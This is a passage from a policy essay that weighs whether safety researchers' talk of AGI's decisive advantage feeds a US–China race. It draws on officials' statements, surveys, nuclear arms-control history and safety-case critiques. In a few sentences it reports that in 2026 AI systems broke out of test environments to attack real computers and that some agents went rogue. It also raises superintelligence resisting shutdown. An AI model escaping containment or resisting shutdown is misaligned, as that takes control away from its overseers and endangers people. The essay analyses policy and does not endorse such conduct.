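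The influence of safety researchers may be impossible to separate from that of companies. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, and in a 2024 essay Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. He credited the strategy to a draft from RAND. An official who picked up the prize view from the essay would have got it from a company, a safety researcher and a think tank.

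When Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, several of his advisers rejected the forecast behind Biden's policy. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, the president's AI czar, said that winning the race meant getting the world to run on American technology rather than China's. He therefore thought it better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Someone who expected AGI to settle the contest would want the opposite. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and aimed to win it through exports, new data centres and lighter regulation. Companies also race one another for customers and investors, and would do so even if officials were unaware of the idea of decisive advantage.

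This reversal is a problem for anyone who thinks officials are bound to adopt the prize view. AI improved between 2023 and 2025, which should have made the idea more persuasive, yet several of the people closest to the president found it less persuasive. A defender of the premise could reply that Krishnan and Sacks came from technology investment and did not speak for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, whose staff mostly stay when presidents change. That is fair, but the defender would then have to show that those staff hold the belief, and there is much less public evidence about what they think.

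### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The strongest official endorsement of a race to AGI came on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations.

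The Commission offered little evidence for it. Obsolete found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the sections recommending the race, and nothing to support the claim that China was racing too. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that China was racing. The Commission defined AGI as AI that is as good as people or better across all cognitive domains and that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition leaves unclear whether a system that only equalled people would count, and so when the programme would have succeeded.

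Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table", referring to the recommendation, and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. In May 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, he still said he assumed China's best work was "behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times.

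If the United States should always assume that its rival is further ahead than it looks, as Kuiken argues, then finding no Chinese AGI project is no reason to wait. American officials reasoned similarly in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap", believing that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens.

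Kuiken did not tell Axios where he got the idea. He or his colleagues could have read *Situational Awareness*, which came out five months before the recommendation and clearly resembles it, but timing and resemblance are weak evidence of influence. A company could also have supplied the idea, since Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. Neither Kuiken's interview nor Obsolete's article establishes whether the Commission drew on the essays, on companies or on neither.

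Helberg's own argument didn't depend on AI safety writing. He told Reuters that the first countries to exploit periods of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Anyone who has studied the history of steamships or gunpowder could say the same, and could apply it to AGI from news coverage alone. His claim is weaker than the full prize view, because a shift in the balance of power may be modest and temporary, but it is enough to justify a race.

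When Axios raised the main objection, the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the United States had it than China, and that there were risks to confront along the way. The episode gives some support to the premise, since a commissioner not known to have been influenced by safety researchers made racing for AGI his priority. It gives less support to the claim that security institutions will do the same, because the Commission can only advise Congress and runs no programmes of its own.

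A year later the government did start a project that it compared to the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which directed the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data with the computing power of its national laboratories and use AI to speed up research. The order described this as part of a race for technological dominance. But the Mission was meant to apply AI to science, whereas the Commission had asked for a programme to build AGI first. The Genesis Mission is therefore good evidence that the White House wanted to lead in AI, but not that it expected AGI to be decisive.

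### AI as commerce

In March 2025, soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, the policy writer Anton Leicht objected in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that the paper treated the securitisation of AI as inevitable, as many people did. He worried that such predictions could help bring it about, and he thought the evidence then pointed the other way.

Leicht found no sign that the Pentagon was hiring major AI researchers, buying chips on a large scale or signing broad contracts with AI companies. Its existing AI contracts, including a recent one with Scale AI, were a tiny part of the defence budget. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, described AI's immediate value in terms of data analysis. When Trump announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks, although he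 could easily have presented it as a military triumph. In China, the Communist Party was about as involved with AI laboratories as with carmakers, and much less involved than with its military contractors.

Leicht also gave reasons why this might last. Private investors were already paying for American AI, and they might stop if the government took over. Competition between laboratories kept progress fast, so officials had no stagnant industry to rescue. Taking control would cost a lot of public money and offend the technology investors in Trump's coalition, who wanted the government to stay out. The internet and the personal computer had become vital to national power while remaining mostly in private hands. Leicht still thought securitisation was possible, and said that an external shock could easily outweigh these reasons.

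Most of his evidence about the Pentagon is now out of date. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for accelerating its use of AI, which stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." By then it was negotiating with Anthropic over the terms for using the company's models, and the talks broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to bring the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster. A review of procurement documents from China's armed forces also found sustained interest in using AI to detect American ships and satellites.

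Leicht's point about money has held up better. OpenAI researchers estimated in early 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeded the military research budget of nearly every country. AI has become more securitised since Leicht wrote, but the American government has become an impatient customer of AI companies without taking ownership of them. We can infer little from this about whether officials accept the prize view, since a general can want better target recognition by next spring without having an opinion on what happens when AI can do its own research.

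### What practitioners believe

The best available evidence about people inside security institutions is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people and received 111 completed responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the American government, typically for about ten years. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked in the Defense Department, and others came from the State Department, the White House, Congress and the intelligence agencies.

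The survey had more than 70 questions. These were the answers most relevant to the prize view:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80 per cent said by 2035 |
| When will AI far surpass it? | Median 2038; twenty respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 per cent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent |
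| Should the country favour speed or safety? | 38 per cent balanced, 32 per cent leaned towards safety, 29 per cent towards speed |
| Which kind of AI should come first? | 10 per cent chose highly autonomous, general-purpose systems |
| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China? | 54 per cent said it would increase, 7 per cent that it would fall |
| Should the United States seek arms control for AI-enabled weapons? | 61 per cent yes, 10 per cent no |

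None of the 58 findings concerns whether the first state to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage, so the survey provides only indirect evidence about the prize view. Most respondents expected AGI within ten years, which removes Baum's old reason for avoiding the subject, that officials would think it far-fetched. But they showed little enthusiasm for racing to build it. Highly autonomous, general-purpose AI, which is roughly what a state would need to win such a race, was the least popular of the four kinds of system in the survey. When respondents wrote about AI's opportunities, they named health and medicine far more often than anything else. When they mentioned conflict, they mostly wrote about preventing it rather than winning it, although a vocal minority insisted on American primacy.

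None of this rules out a belief in decisive advantage. Hendrycks and his co-authors held that belief and still opposed the race. One respondent instead thought the decisive contest was over which countries' models become standard for the governments and armies of third countries, which is close to what Sacks meant by winning.

Generalising from these people to their colleagues requires care for two reasons. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited them through professional networks and other respondents' suggestions, and 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. These respondents are therefore among the officials most likely to have read or met safety researchers. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

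The respondents agreed almost unanimously that their colleagues in national security underestimate how fast AI is improving. One wrote that the national security enterprise "does not yet feel the AGI", and another that it was still fighting the war of 2023. If they were right, many officials in mid-2026 did not yet hold the belief that should lead them to the prize view.

OpenAI's researchers heard something similar from more senior people. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues thanked 18 people for speaking with them, including former national security adviser H. R. McMaster, two former deputy national security advisers and the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. A few were economists, including OpenAI's chief economist. The paper quotes individuals and describes common themes but doesn't count answers, so it can't show how many interviewees held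 any particular view.

The main theme of the interviews was uncertainty. No interviewee was confident that they could predict the future of AI or the best response to it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers were torn between claims that AI would end the human race and claims that it could not add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee said that officials had plenty of information but lacked a "visceral belief" in it. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, came closest to the prize view. He said that the most important thing was "to get there first", but he was thinking about fusion power and cheap electric cars, and the prize he had in mind was the world economy.

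Pruet and colleagues discussed decisive advantage, and they cited *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* for the idea that a small lead could bring it. Aschenbrenner wrote the first and Kokotajlo co-wrote the second, and both had also warned about losing control of AI. But one example in the paper suggests how defence planners might arrive at the same worry from their own concerns. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's progress at the old pace by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned new missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. These submarines deter an attack only as long as nobody can find them. A naval planner who worked through this example would have reason to fear a rival's lead without having read about superintelligence.

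Pruet and colleagues also suggested why such worries have not produced more action. If the defence community can't tell whether AI will bring a decisive advantage, expensive preparations for one look premature. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy and one of their interviewees, had already complained about the lack of action. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that the Pentagon was well aware of AI and didn't need a wake-up call, but did need "to get out of bed."

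Danzig wanted haste because he saw an advantage in being first to use AI to find flaws in software. The first country to do so could repair its own systems before anyone attacked them, and could plant hidden weaknesses in an opponent's systems as a deterrent. He called this advantage "significant but perishable". Moving fast would help a country gain it, but the country would have to keep winning it again, so it would not amount to lasting superiority. He was sceptical of AGI as a concept and expected AI to advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others.

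He also thought talk of AGI was making the Pentagon slower, because officials excused their inaction by saying AGI would soon change everything. He compared them to people who thought, after nuclear weapons arrived, that strong conventional forces were no longer necessary. So an institution might believe AGI will be decisive and respond by waiting for it. Both sides of the debate about silence tend to overlook this possibility. The survey respondents, too, blamed slow procurement and a fear of failure for holding back the use of AI.

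These sources are less independent than they look. OpenAI interviewed Shanahan, who also co-wrote the foreword to the survey report. It also interviewed Matheny, who by then ran RAND, where Danzig sat on the board. Much of what is publicly known about American security officials' views on AGI comes from a fairly small circle of people, which has included safety researchers for years. Comparable evidence about Chinese officials is even scarcer.

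### How likely each claim is

Security officials in Washington and Beijing almost certainly want their countries to lead in AI. They wanted this by 2017, before most of them had any contact with safety researchers, and no plausible amount of silence from those researchers would have stopped them.

The belief that AGI would be decisive is much less firmly established. Parts of the Biden administration held it, and Kuiken's commission came close to it. Several of Trump's advisers rejected it, Chinese planning documents do not express it, and Danzig doubted it while urging the Pentagon to hurry. It will probably spread if AI keeps improving, because the people surveyed in 2026 already expected AGI by the early 2030s. In the summer of 2026, AI systems also broke out of their test environments and attacked real computers. This gave officials a reason to take powerful AI seriously, though perhaps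 as much to fear it as to want it. The prize view seems more likely than not to prevail in American security institutions within a decade, but no measurement supports this judgement. The evidence on China is too thin to make a similar judgement there.

American officials probably did not reach the prize view independently of safety writing. In the Biden administration, the idea came with people and money from the safety movement, while the source of the Commission's belief is unknown. But the argument for speaking depends on what officials would conclude if researchers kept quiet from now on. *Superintelligence* and *Situational Awareness* are already published, companies have their own reasons to talk about a race with China, and a planner can work out much of the view by thinking about submarines. Silence today would therefore have less effect than silence in 2014 might have had.

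This puts *P*, the earlier model's chance that security institutions adopt the prize view under silence, above 0.5 and probably below 0.9. In almost all of that range, engagement can still raise *P* enough to do more harm than good, so someone who speaks to officials about decisive advantage cannot assume that the officials have already made up their minds.

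## Do safety concerns survive when officials take up the claim about advantage?

Officials can accept what researchers tell them about decisive advantage and ignore the warnings attached to it. Leung feared this in 2018, when she knew of no case in which a security institution had adopted a story about long-term risk. If she was right, the third premise fails, and engagement only strengthens the prize view. The second premise also fails if officials hear about loss of control from others anyway. Nuclear history bears mainly on the third premise, and the American debate of 2025 and 2026 bears on both.

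### How an organisation divides a message

Selective uptake happens when an organisation acts on the part of a message that suits its existing work and neglects the rest, which it can do without bad faith. Suppose researchers tell a defence ministry that AGI could give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that the people who build it might lose control of it. The official who receives this passes the claim about advantage to the offices that assess foreign weapons and buy new ones, which have staff, a budget and contractors eager to bid for the work. The warning about losing control implies that the ministry should build more slowly or let outsiders inspect what it builds, but no office exists to do either. Until someone creates one, or a body outside the ministry takes up the cause, the ministry funds work on the claim about advantage and neglects the warning.

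Advisers can also drop the warning as they pass the message up to a minister. Suppose four advisers summarise it in turn, and each has, to use invented numbers, a 0.9 chance of keeping the claim about advantage and a 0.6 chance of keeping the warning. The claim then has a 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, chance of reaching the minister, and the warning a 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, chance. A moderate preference by each adviser can therefore make the minister about five times as likely to hear the claim as the warning.

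Whether officials act on a safety warning depends on what it would require of them. Commanders want weapons they can control, so a request for more reliable AI suits an army better than a request for delay. Even measures that strengthen command may need support from outside the military. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without authorization. Much of the pressure for the locks had come from members of Congress and a weapons-laboratory scientist who had toured the bases and seen how lightly the troops guarded the bombs.

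### The atomic scientists, 1939 to 1945

The physicist Leo Szilard at first tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Katja Grace's study of Szilard. Grace found that his campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, although it probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists more aware of how others might apply their work.

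Szilard also tried to alert the government. He helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Albert Einstein signed. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He asked for closer contact between the government and physicists, faster experiments and a secure supply of ore. Roosevelt set up a small committee, which provided $6,000 for experiments. The large American programme began only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. A famous scientist's warning about a rival was enough to make officials look into the weapon, but they wanted evidence that it would work before they spent much on it.

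Einstein's letter did not propose restraint. That proposal came five years later, after the army had taken over the project and built whole towns for it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready. He expected the Soviets to build their own eventually, and thought an agreement on control would be much harder to reach once one side had surprised the other. His meeting with Winston Churchill in May went badly. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic when he received Bohr in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Soviet spies got through the project's security anyway, as Hatz recounts from work by the philosopher Toby Ord.

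By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. The danger Szilard and Einstein had used to justify the project was gone. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but the work continued.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. A committee advising Stimson had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and its scientific panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

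The story is a good example of selective uptake, but a poor test of the third premise. Szilard and Einstein gave officials only the claim, whereas safety researchers who engage want to give them the claim and the warning together. Those who later brought the warning were asking wartime leaders to give up part of the value of a nearly finished weapon. A defender of engagement could fairly conclude that researchers should raise restraint at the start, before an institution has invested billions of dollars and thousands of careers in the other course. But we can't know whether Roosevelt would have paid attention to a paragraph on international control in 1939.

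The scientists' ideas reached official policy after the war. Hatz describes the years from 1944 to 1951 as a period when governments considered proposals that would normally have looked naive. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the new system was working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. American officials had accepted the case for international control, but in a form that required the fewest concessions from their own country at the beginning.

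### Arms control, 1958 to 1972

Scientists and strategists did better from the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, President Eisenhower moved his science advisers into the White House. The following summer, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out how each side could detect the other's nuclear tests. Their work led to formal negotiations and, in 1963, to a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

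Meanwhile, the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, among others, were developing a theory of arms control that did not depend on friendship between the two sides. Its most surprising application was to missile defence. Suppose one side builds a system that can shoot down incoming missiles. The other fears that its missiles would no longer get through if it had to retaliate, so it builds more, and the first side expands its defences in response. Both sides spend more, and a crisis becomes more dangerous. Each side has more reason to shoot first, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a surprise first strike. The theorists concluded that two enemies could both be safer if neither defended itself against missiles.

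Officials took years to accept this. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put the argument to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, and Kosygin rejected the idea that defending one's people could be harmful. McNamara himself announced a limited American missile defence three months later. Scientists testified against a revised version in 1969, and the Senate came within one vote of blocking it. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two sites with 100 interceptors per site.

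In a 1992 study, the political scientist Emanuel Adler credited the emergence of nuclear arms control to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. On his account, these experts gave American officials a way of understanding the nuclear problem, and that understanding then spread to the Soviet Union.

The arms controllers had four advantages over Bohr and Franck:

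- **Access.** Bohr had one meeting with each leader. The arms controllers advised presidents, worked for McNamara in the Pentagon and spent years on the subject at RAND and in universities. From 1961 they also had an agency of their own, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose staff were paid to argue for restraint.
- **Timing.** They had more than a decade to make their case, and although both countries were building missile defences, neither had yet built a full national system.
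- **A rival ready to negotiate.** By the late 1960s the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles and could destroy the United States whoever fired first. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.
- **The institution's own interest.** The armed forces gave up an expensive defence that might not have worked, and kept their missiles. A companion agreement froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads, which both sides increased by thousands during the 1970s. American military chiefs backed the agreements while insisting on money for new submarines and bombers.

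Safety researchers in 2026 have more access than Bohr had, and AGI does not yet exist. Mutual vulnerability is harder to reproduce, and the claim about decisive advantage makes it harder still. The superpowers accepted limits because neither could see a way out of its vulnerability, and a researcher who tells officials that AGI could undo nuclear deterrence is describing one. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose keeping both sides vulnerable through the threat of sabotage. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence could have the same effect, since it would endanger both countries, but only if officials on both sides believe the warning.

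### What officials said after hearing the warning

A few American politicians have responded publicly to both parts of the message. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025), the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat questioned Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*. Later that month Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up enslaved to its AI. He remembered the warning well enough to take the question of a pause seriously, but his fear of China kept him from saying yes, as advocates of silence would predict.

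Members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party were more receptive in June 2025, when Beall told them that nobody could win the race to superintelligence. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, said he was working on a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values. Another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, asked whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question is modest support for the third premise, since it shows that at least one listener understood how loss of control differs from a Chinese victory. The committee investigates competition with China but can't write legislation, so members who wanted to act on the warning had to do so outside the committee.

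Senator Ted Cruz of Texas is the best-known example of an official who heard the warning about AI's dangers and still wanted to race China. He chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department, which has its own AI safety researchers. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, he asked Elon Musk on his podcast in 2025 about the risk of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent within ten years, and GovTech reported that Cruz considered the risk worth taking to beat China. In the automated transcript on PolitiQuote's *We're in a race to win AI*, Cruz says that if such machines are coming, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese".

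Cruz said much the same to Politico in September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (Nellis, 2026) reported Cruz's remarks with disgust. El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA* gives his reasoning at greater length. Cruz said that China was taking no precautions and moving at full speed, and that the United States was only about six months ahead. He argued that if the government shut down the American industry, China would catch up within six months and then pull ahead, leaving the United States without the tools to defend itself. He added that the country needed a balance.

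In 2025 Cruz asked about machines that annihilate humanity, but his answer was about who would own them. An American robot is preferable to a Chinese one if robots obey their owners, but its nationality is little comfort if they don't. Aschenbrenner thought the leader might need a six-month safety pause, which would use up the entire American lead by Cruz's estimate.

However, Cruz did not dismiss the danger altogether. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, a page about two earlier appearances, presents him as favouring both faster AI development and managing its risks. In the week of the Politico interview, he was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reports that Cruz described it as covering "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats".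 Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Coxon had warned about AI that escapes human control, but Cruz named two kinds of weapon that Congress has worried about for decades. This is a subtler kind of selective uptake, where an official acts on a warning after turning it into a more familiar one. But the senators had not published their draft when Cruz described it, and a broad duty of care could still cover loss of control.

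The people with direct authority over the armed forces were publicly more dismissive of these warnings than many legislators. Asked about the warnings, President Trump told an interviewer that the government would sound the alarm and would always have something to stop a dangerous robot, El Destape reported. In posts a few days later, he called AI risk a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, an opinion article in The American Conservative, describes these posts and adds that the Pentagon amplified his message by proclaiming itself an "AI-first" department. According to the article, the president's allies had settled on beating China as their main reason for rejecting restraint.

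Some legislators wanted to act on the warning without endorsing it. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He proposed making companies liable for damage caused by AI agents they design recklessly, and users liable for deploying agents recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He opposed an exemption from competition law that would let AI companies work together, which he saw as collusion. Liability would give companies a reason to control their agents better, but it only works if someone survives to sue, so it does little about the catastrophe that Coxon described.

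Others in Congress accepted almost all of the case for restraint. At an assembly in Washington in September 2026, Representative Greg Casar said that "no one can win the AI arms race". Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* notes that the Future of Life Institute organised the event, so the audience was friendly. Casar leads the progressive Democrats in the House, Sanders is well to the left of his colleagues, and neither heads a defence or intelligence committee. Their support matters for legislation, but it is little evidence of what security institutions will accept.

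Officials also differ about what they want to control. At a House roundtable on AI and American power, one concern was that a model's moral standards might stop armed forces from taking lethal action, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Min. A safety researcher and a general can both demand AI that does what its operators intend, but the general may mainly want it to use lethal force when ordered.

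### Who delivered the warning

The events of September 2026 count against the second premise more than the third. Coxon's warning spread on social media. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and, according to The American Conservative, put the odds of human extinction above 10 per cent. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules after some of its agents went rogue. According to the Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026), the response in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included several lawmakers who had seldom been forceful in debates about AI.

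None of this required researchers to brief officials about decisive advantage. Researchers can warn loudly about loss of control while staying silent about decisive advantage, and Coxon and Hubinger mostly warned about loss of control. Incidents with real systems also got officials' attention, and they would have happened whatever researchers said about the balance of power. The chance that officials hear about loss of control without engagement is therefore higher in late 2026 than the 0.1 in the earlier illustration, so engagement can raise that chance by less.

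A defender could reply that officials may hear a warning without connecting it to the race. Cruz knew about the danger and still treated Chinese AI as the worse outcome. Beall's two-race argument addresses this belief. A warning alone gives a hawk a risk to weigh against the decisive advantage of winning, whereas Beall denies that there is such an advantage to win. That is a good reason to discuss advantage with officials who already believe in it, but a much weaker reason to raise it with those who don't.

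Most of the new safeguards that legislators proposed would also sit outside the security institutions. The Korea Times reported that a House bill from July 2026, backed by six members from both parties, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security. The senators were also considering giving their new power to the commerce secretary. If these bills pass, the warning will have the separate sponsor it needs, but that sponsor will be a civilian department that does not decide what the Pentagon builds or buys.

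### What an experiment could settle

Public remarks are weak evidence about the effects of a message, because politicians speak partly for voters, and nobody knows what Cruz or Vance would have said after a different briefing. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning security officials to read about decisive advantage, loss of control, both, or neither, and then asking them to divide a fixed budget between faster development and safeguards. If those who read about both gave more to safeguards than those who read about neither, that would support the third premise. If they gave the same amount as those who read only about advantage, the warning about loss of control would have made no difference.

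Survey experiments have tested the related worry that attention to one AI risk reduces concern about others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 people different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is mildly encouraging for those who want officials to consider both advantage and safety. But officials also have to divide a budget, and a ministry that funds one programme has less money for another.

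### When the surviving concern does harm

The argument about selective uptake assumes that officials would be better off if the safety concerns survived. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, dispute this. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have brought a weaker idea of safety into defence, where it is displacing a stronger one.

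The older idea comes from engineering, where society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology and engineers turn that decision into a threshold above which someone must act. Chauncey Starr, who helped to found risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should carry a risk of no more than about one death per 10,000 people a year. Engineers then have to show that a particular system stays below the threshold in a particular setting. Under one common standard with four levels, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed at the strictest level, and up to once in every ten at the loosest. The argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use are called its "safety case".

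AI companies use the term "safety case" in a looser sense, according to Khlaaf and Myers West. A company may claim that its model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe without defining a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. It may also test the model's general abilities instead of its performance in a specific job, although no aviation authority would certify vehicles in general. A defence official may then assume that the model has passed the usual military checks. Talk of a race with China also gives the official a reason not to examine the claim closely. Khlaaf and Myers West cite essays by Amodei and by Hendrycks and Schmidt among their examples of this reasoning.

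They also object to developers making the decision. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. When developers set their own thresholds, they decide in effect how many deaths are tolerable.

If they are right, the earlier model must be changed to allow negative values of *R*, the harm that attached safety concerns remove. *R* would be negative if vague concerns helped unreliable systems get through military approval, and successfully attaching those concerns would then make engagement worse.

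Khlaaf and Myers West's main institutional evidence is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate large general-purpose AI models. The task force tested broad capabilities instead of following established defence practice, and it ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the navy's chief information officer advised against using commercial models in operations because of their inherent security vulnerabilities. This shows that the Pentagon used weaker tests than it could have, but not that safety researchers were the cause. Pressure from hurried officials and from companies selling models might have produced the same result.

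The paper also groups companies that want to sell to the armed forces with people who want those companies to slow down. Hendrycks and his co-authors opposed a race to superintelligence, and Beall wanted shutdown mechanisms that work. Neither position implies that an army should use an unreliable model to choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West called it speculative that models might act on their own. That judgment looks less reasonable after the incidents of 2026, when AI systems reached external computers during tests. But the incidents also support part of their case, because traditional safety analysis is meant for working out how a system might escape its enclosure.

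A defender of engagement could answer that if researchers had stayed silent, there would have been no threshold to weaken. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves accept that governments have yet to agree on tolerable risks for AI. The answer is fair for loss of control, since no military standard specifies an acceptable chance that a superintelligence will resist being turned off. It is much less convincing for ordinary military uses, because the Pentagon already had a safety standard with thresholds for acceptable risk. Researchers who never mentioned AGI would not have weakened that standard.

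The Pentagon's language gives the objection some support. In its January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon used the safety researchers' term "alignment" but ranked the risks of "imperfect alignment" below those of moving too slowly. Unlike an engineering threshold, the word "imperfect" doesn't specify how often a system could disobey before the Pentagon had to stop using it.

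## Whether speaking helps to create the race it warns of

Researchers could persuade officials to take loss of control seriously and still do more harm than good, because talking about decisive advantage might help to start a race that would otherwise have come later or not at all. The fourth premise holds that the benefits of engagement outweigh this harm. To challenge it, critics need to show only that confident talk of a coming race makes one more likely, and that safety researchers add enough to this talk to matter.

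### How a prediction becomes a policy

Leicht explained how this could happen without anyone planning it. Some people predict, out of self-interest or sincere belief, that security institutions will take charge of advanced AI. Others in AI policy hear the prediction from leading companies and think tanks, and rewrite their proposals to suit the government they now expect. Funders then pay for more security work, and drafters produce more security policy. When officials look for ideas about AI, most of what they find assumes that they should be in charge. Leicht joked that people would rush to rename the safety institute. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the month before.

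Suppose ten groups advise a government on AI. Two of them recast their work in terms of national security because they profit from it. A third will do the same once two others have, a fourth once three have, and so on until all ten have changed. If the third group had waited for three others, the process would have stopped at two. One influential essay can therefore have a very large effect or almost none, depending on how close its readers already were to changing their position. If all ten groups end up talking about security, an observer can't easily tell whether they were responding to AI or to each other.

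Leicht thought several kinds of people had reasons to predict securitisation. Leading AI companies could use close ties with the government, and expensive security measures, to keep out newer competitors. Firms that sell AI to armed forces gain when investors expect military demand to grow quickly. Safety advocates could appeal to Republicans, who had little appetite for regulating a commercial product but might want a strategic weapon to be safe and reliable. Other people, he suspected, predicted securitisation just to say that AI would be a very big deal. He had some sympathy with them, but thought they made it harder to tell how involved governments were.

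His remark about safety advocates describes the third premise from a critic's point of view. A researcher who presents loss of control as a security problem so that officials will listen is attaching a safety concern to a subject they care about. Each researcher who does this also gives others another sign that securitisation is coming.

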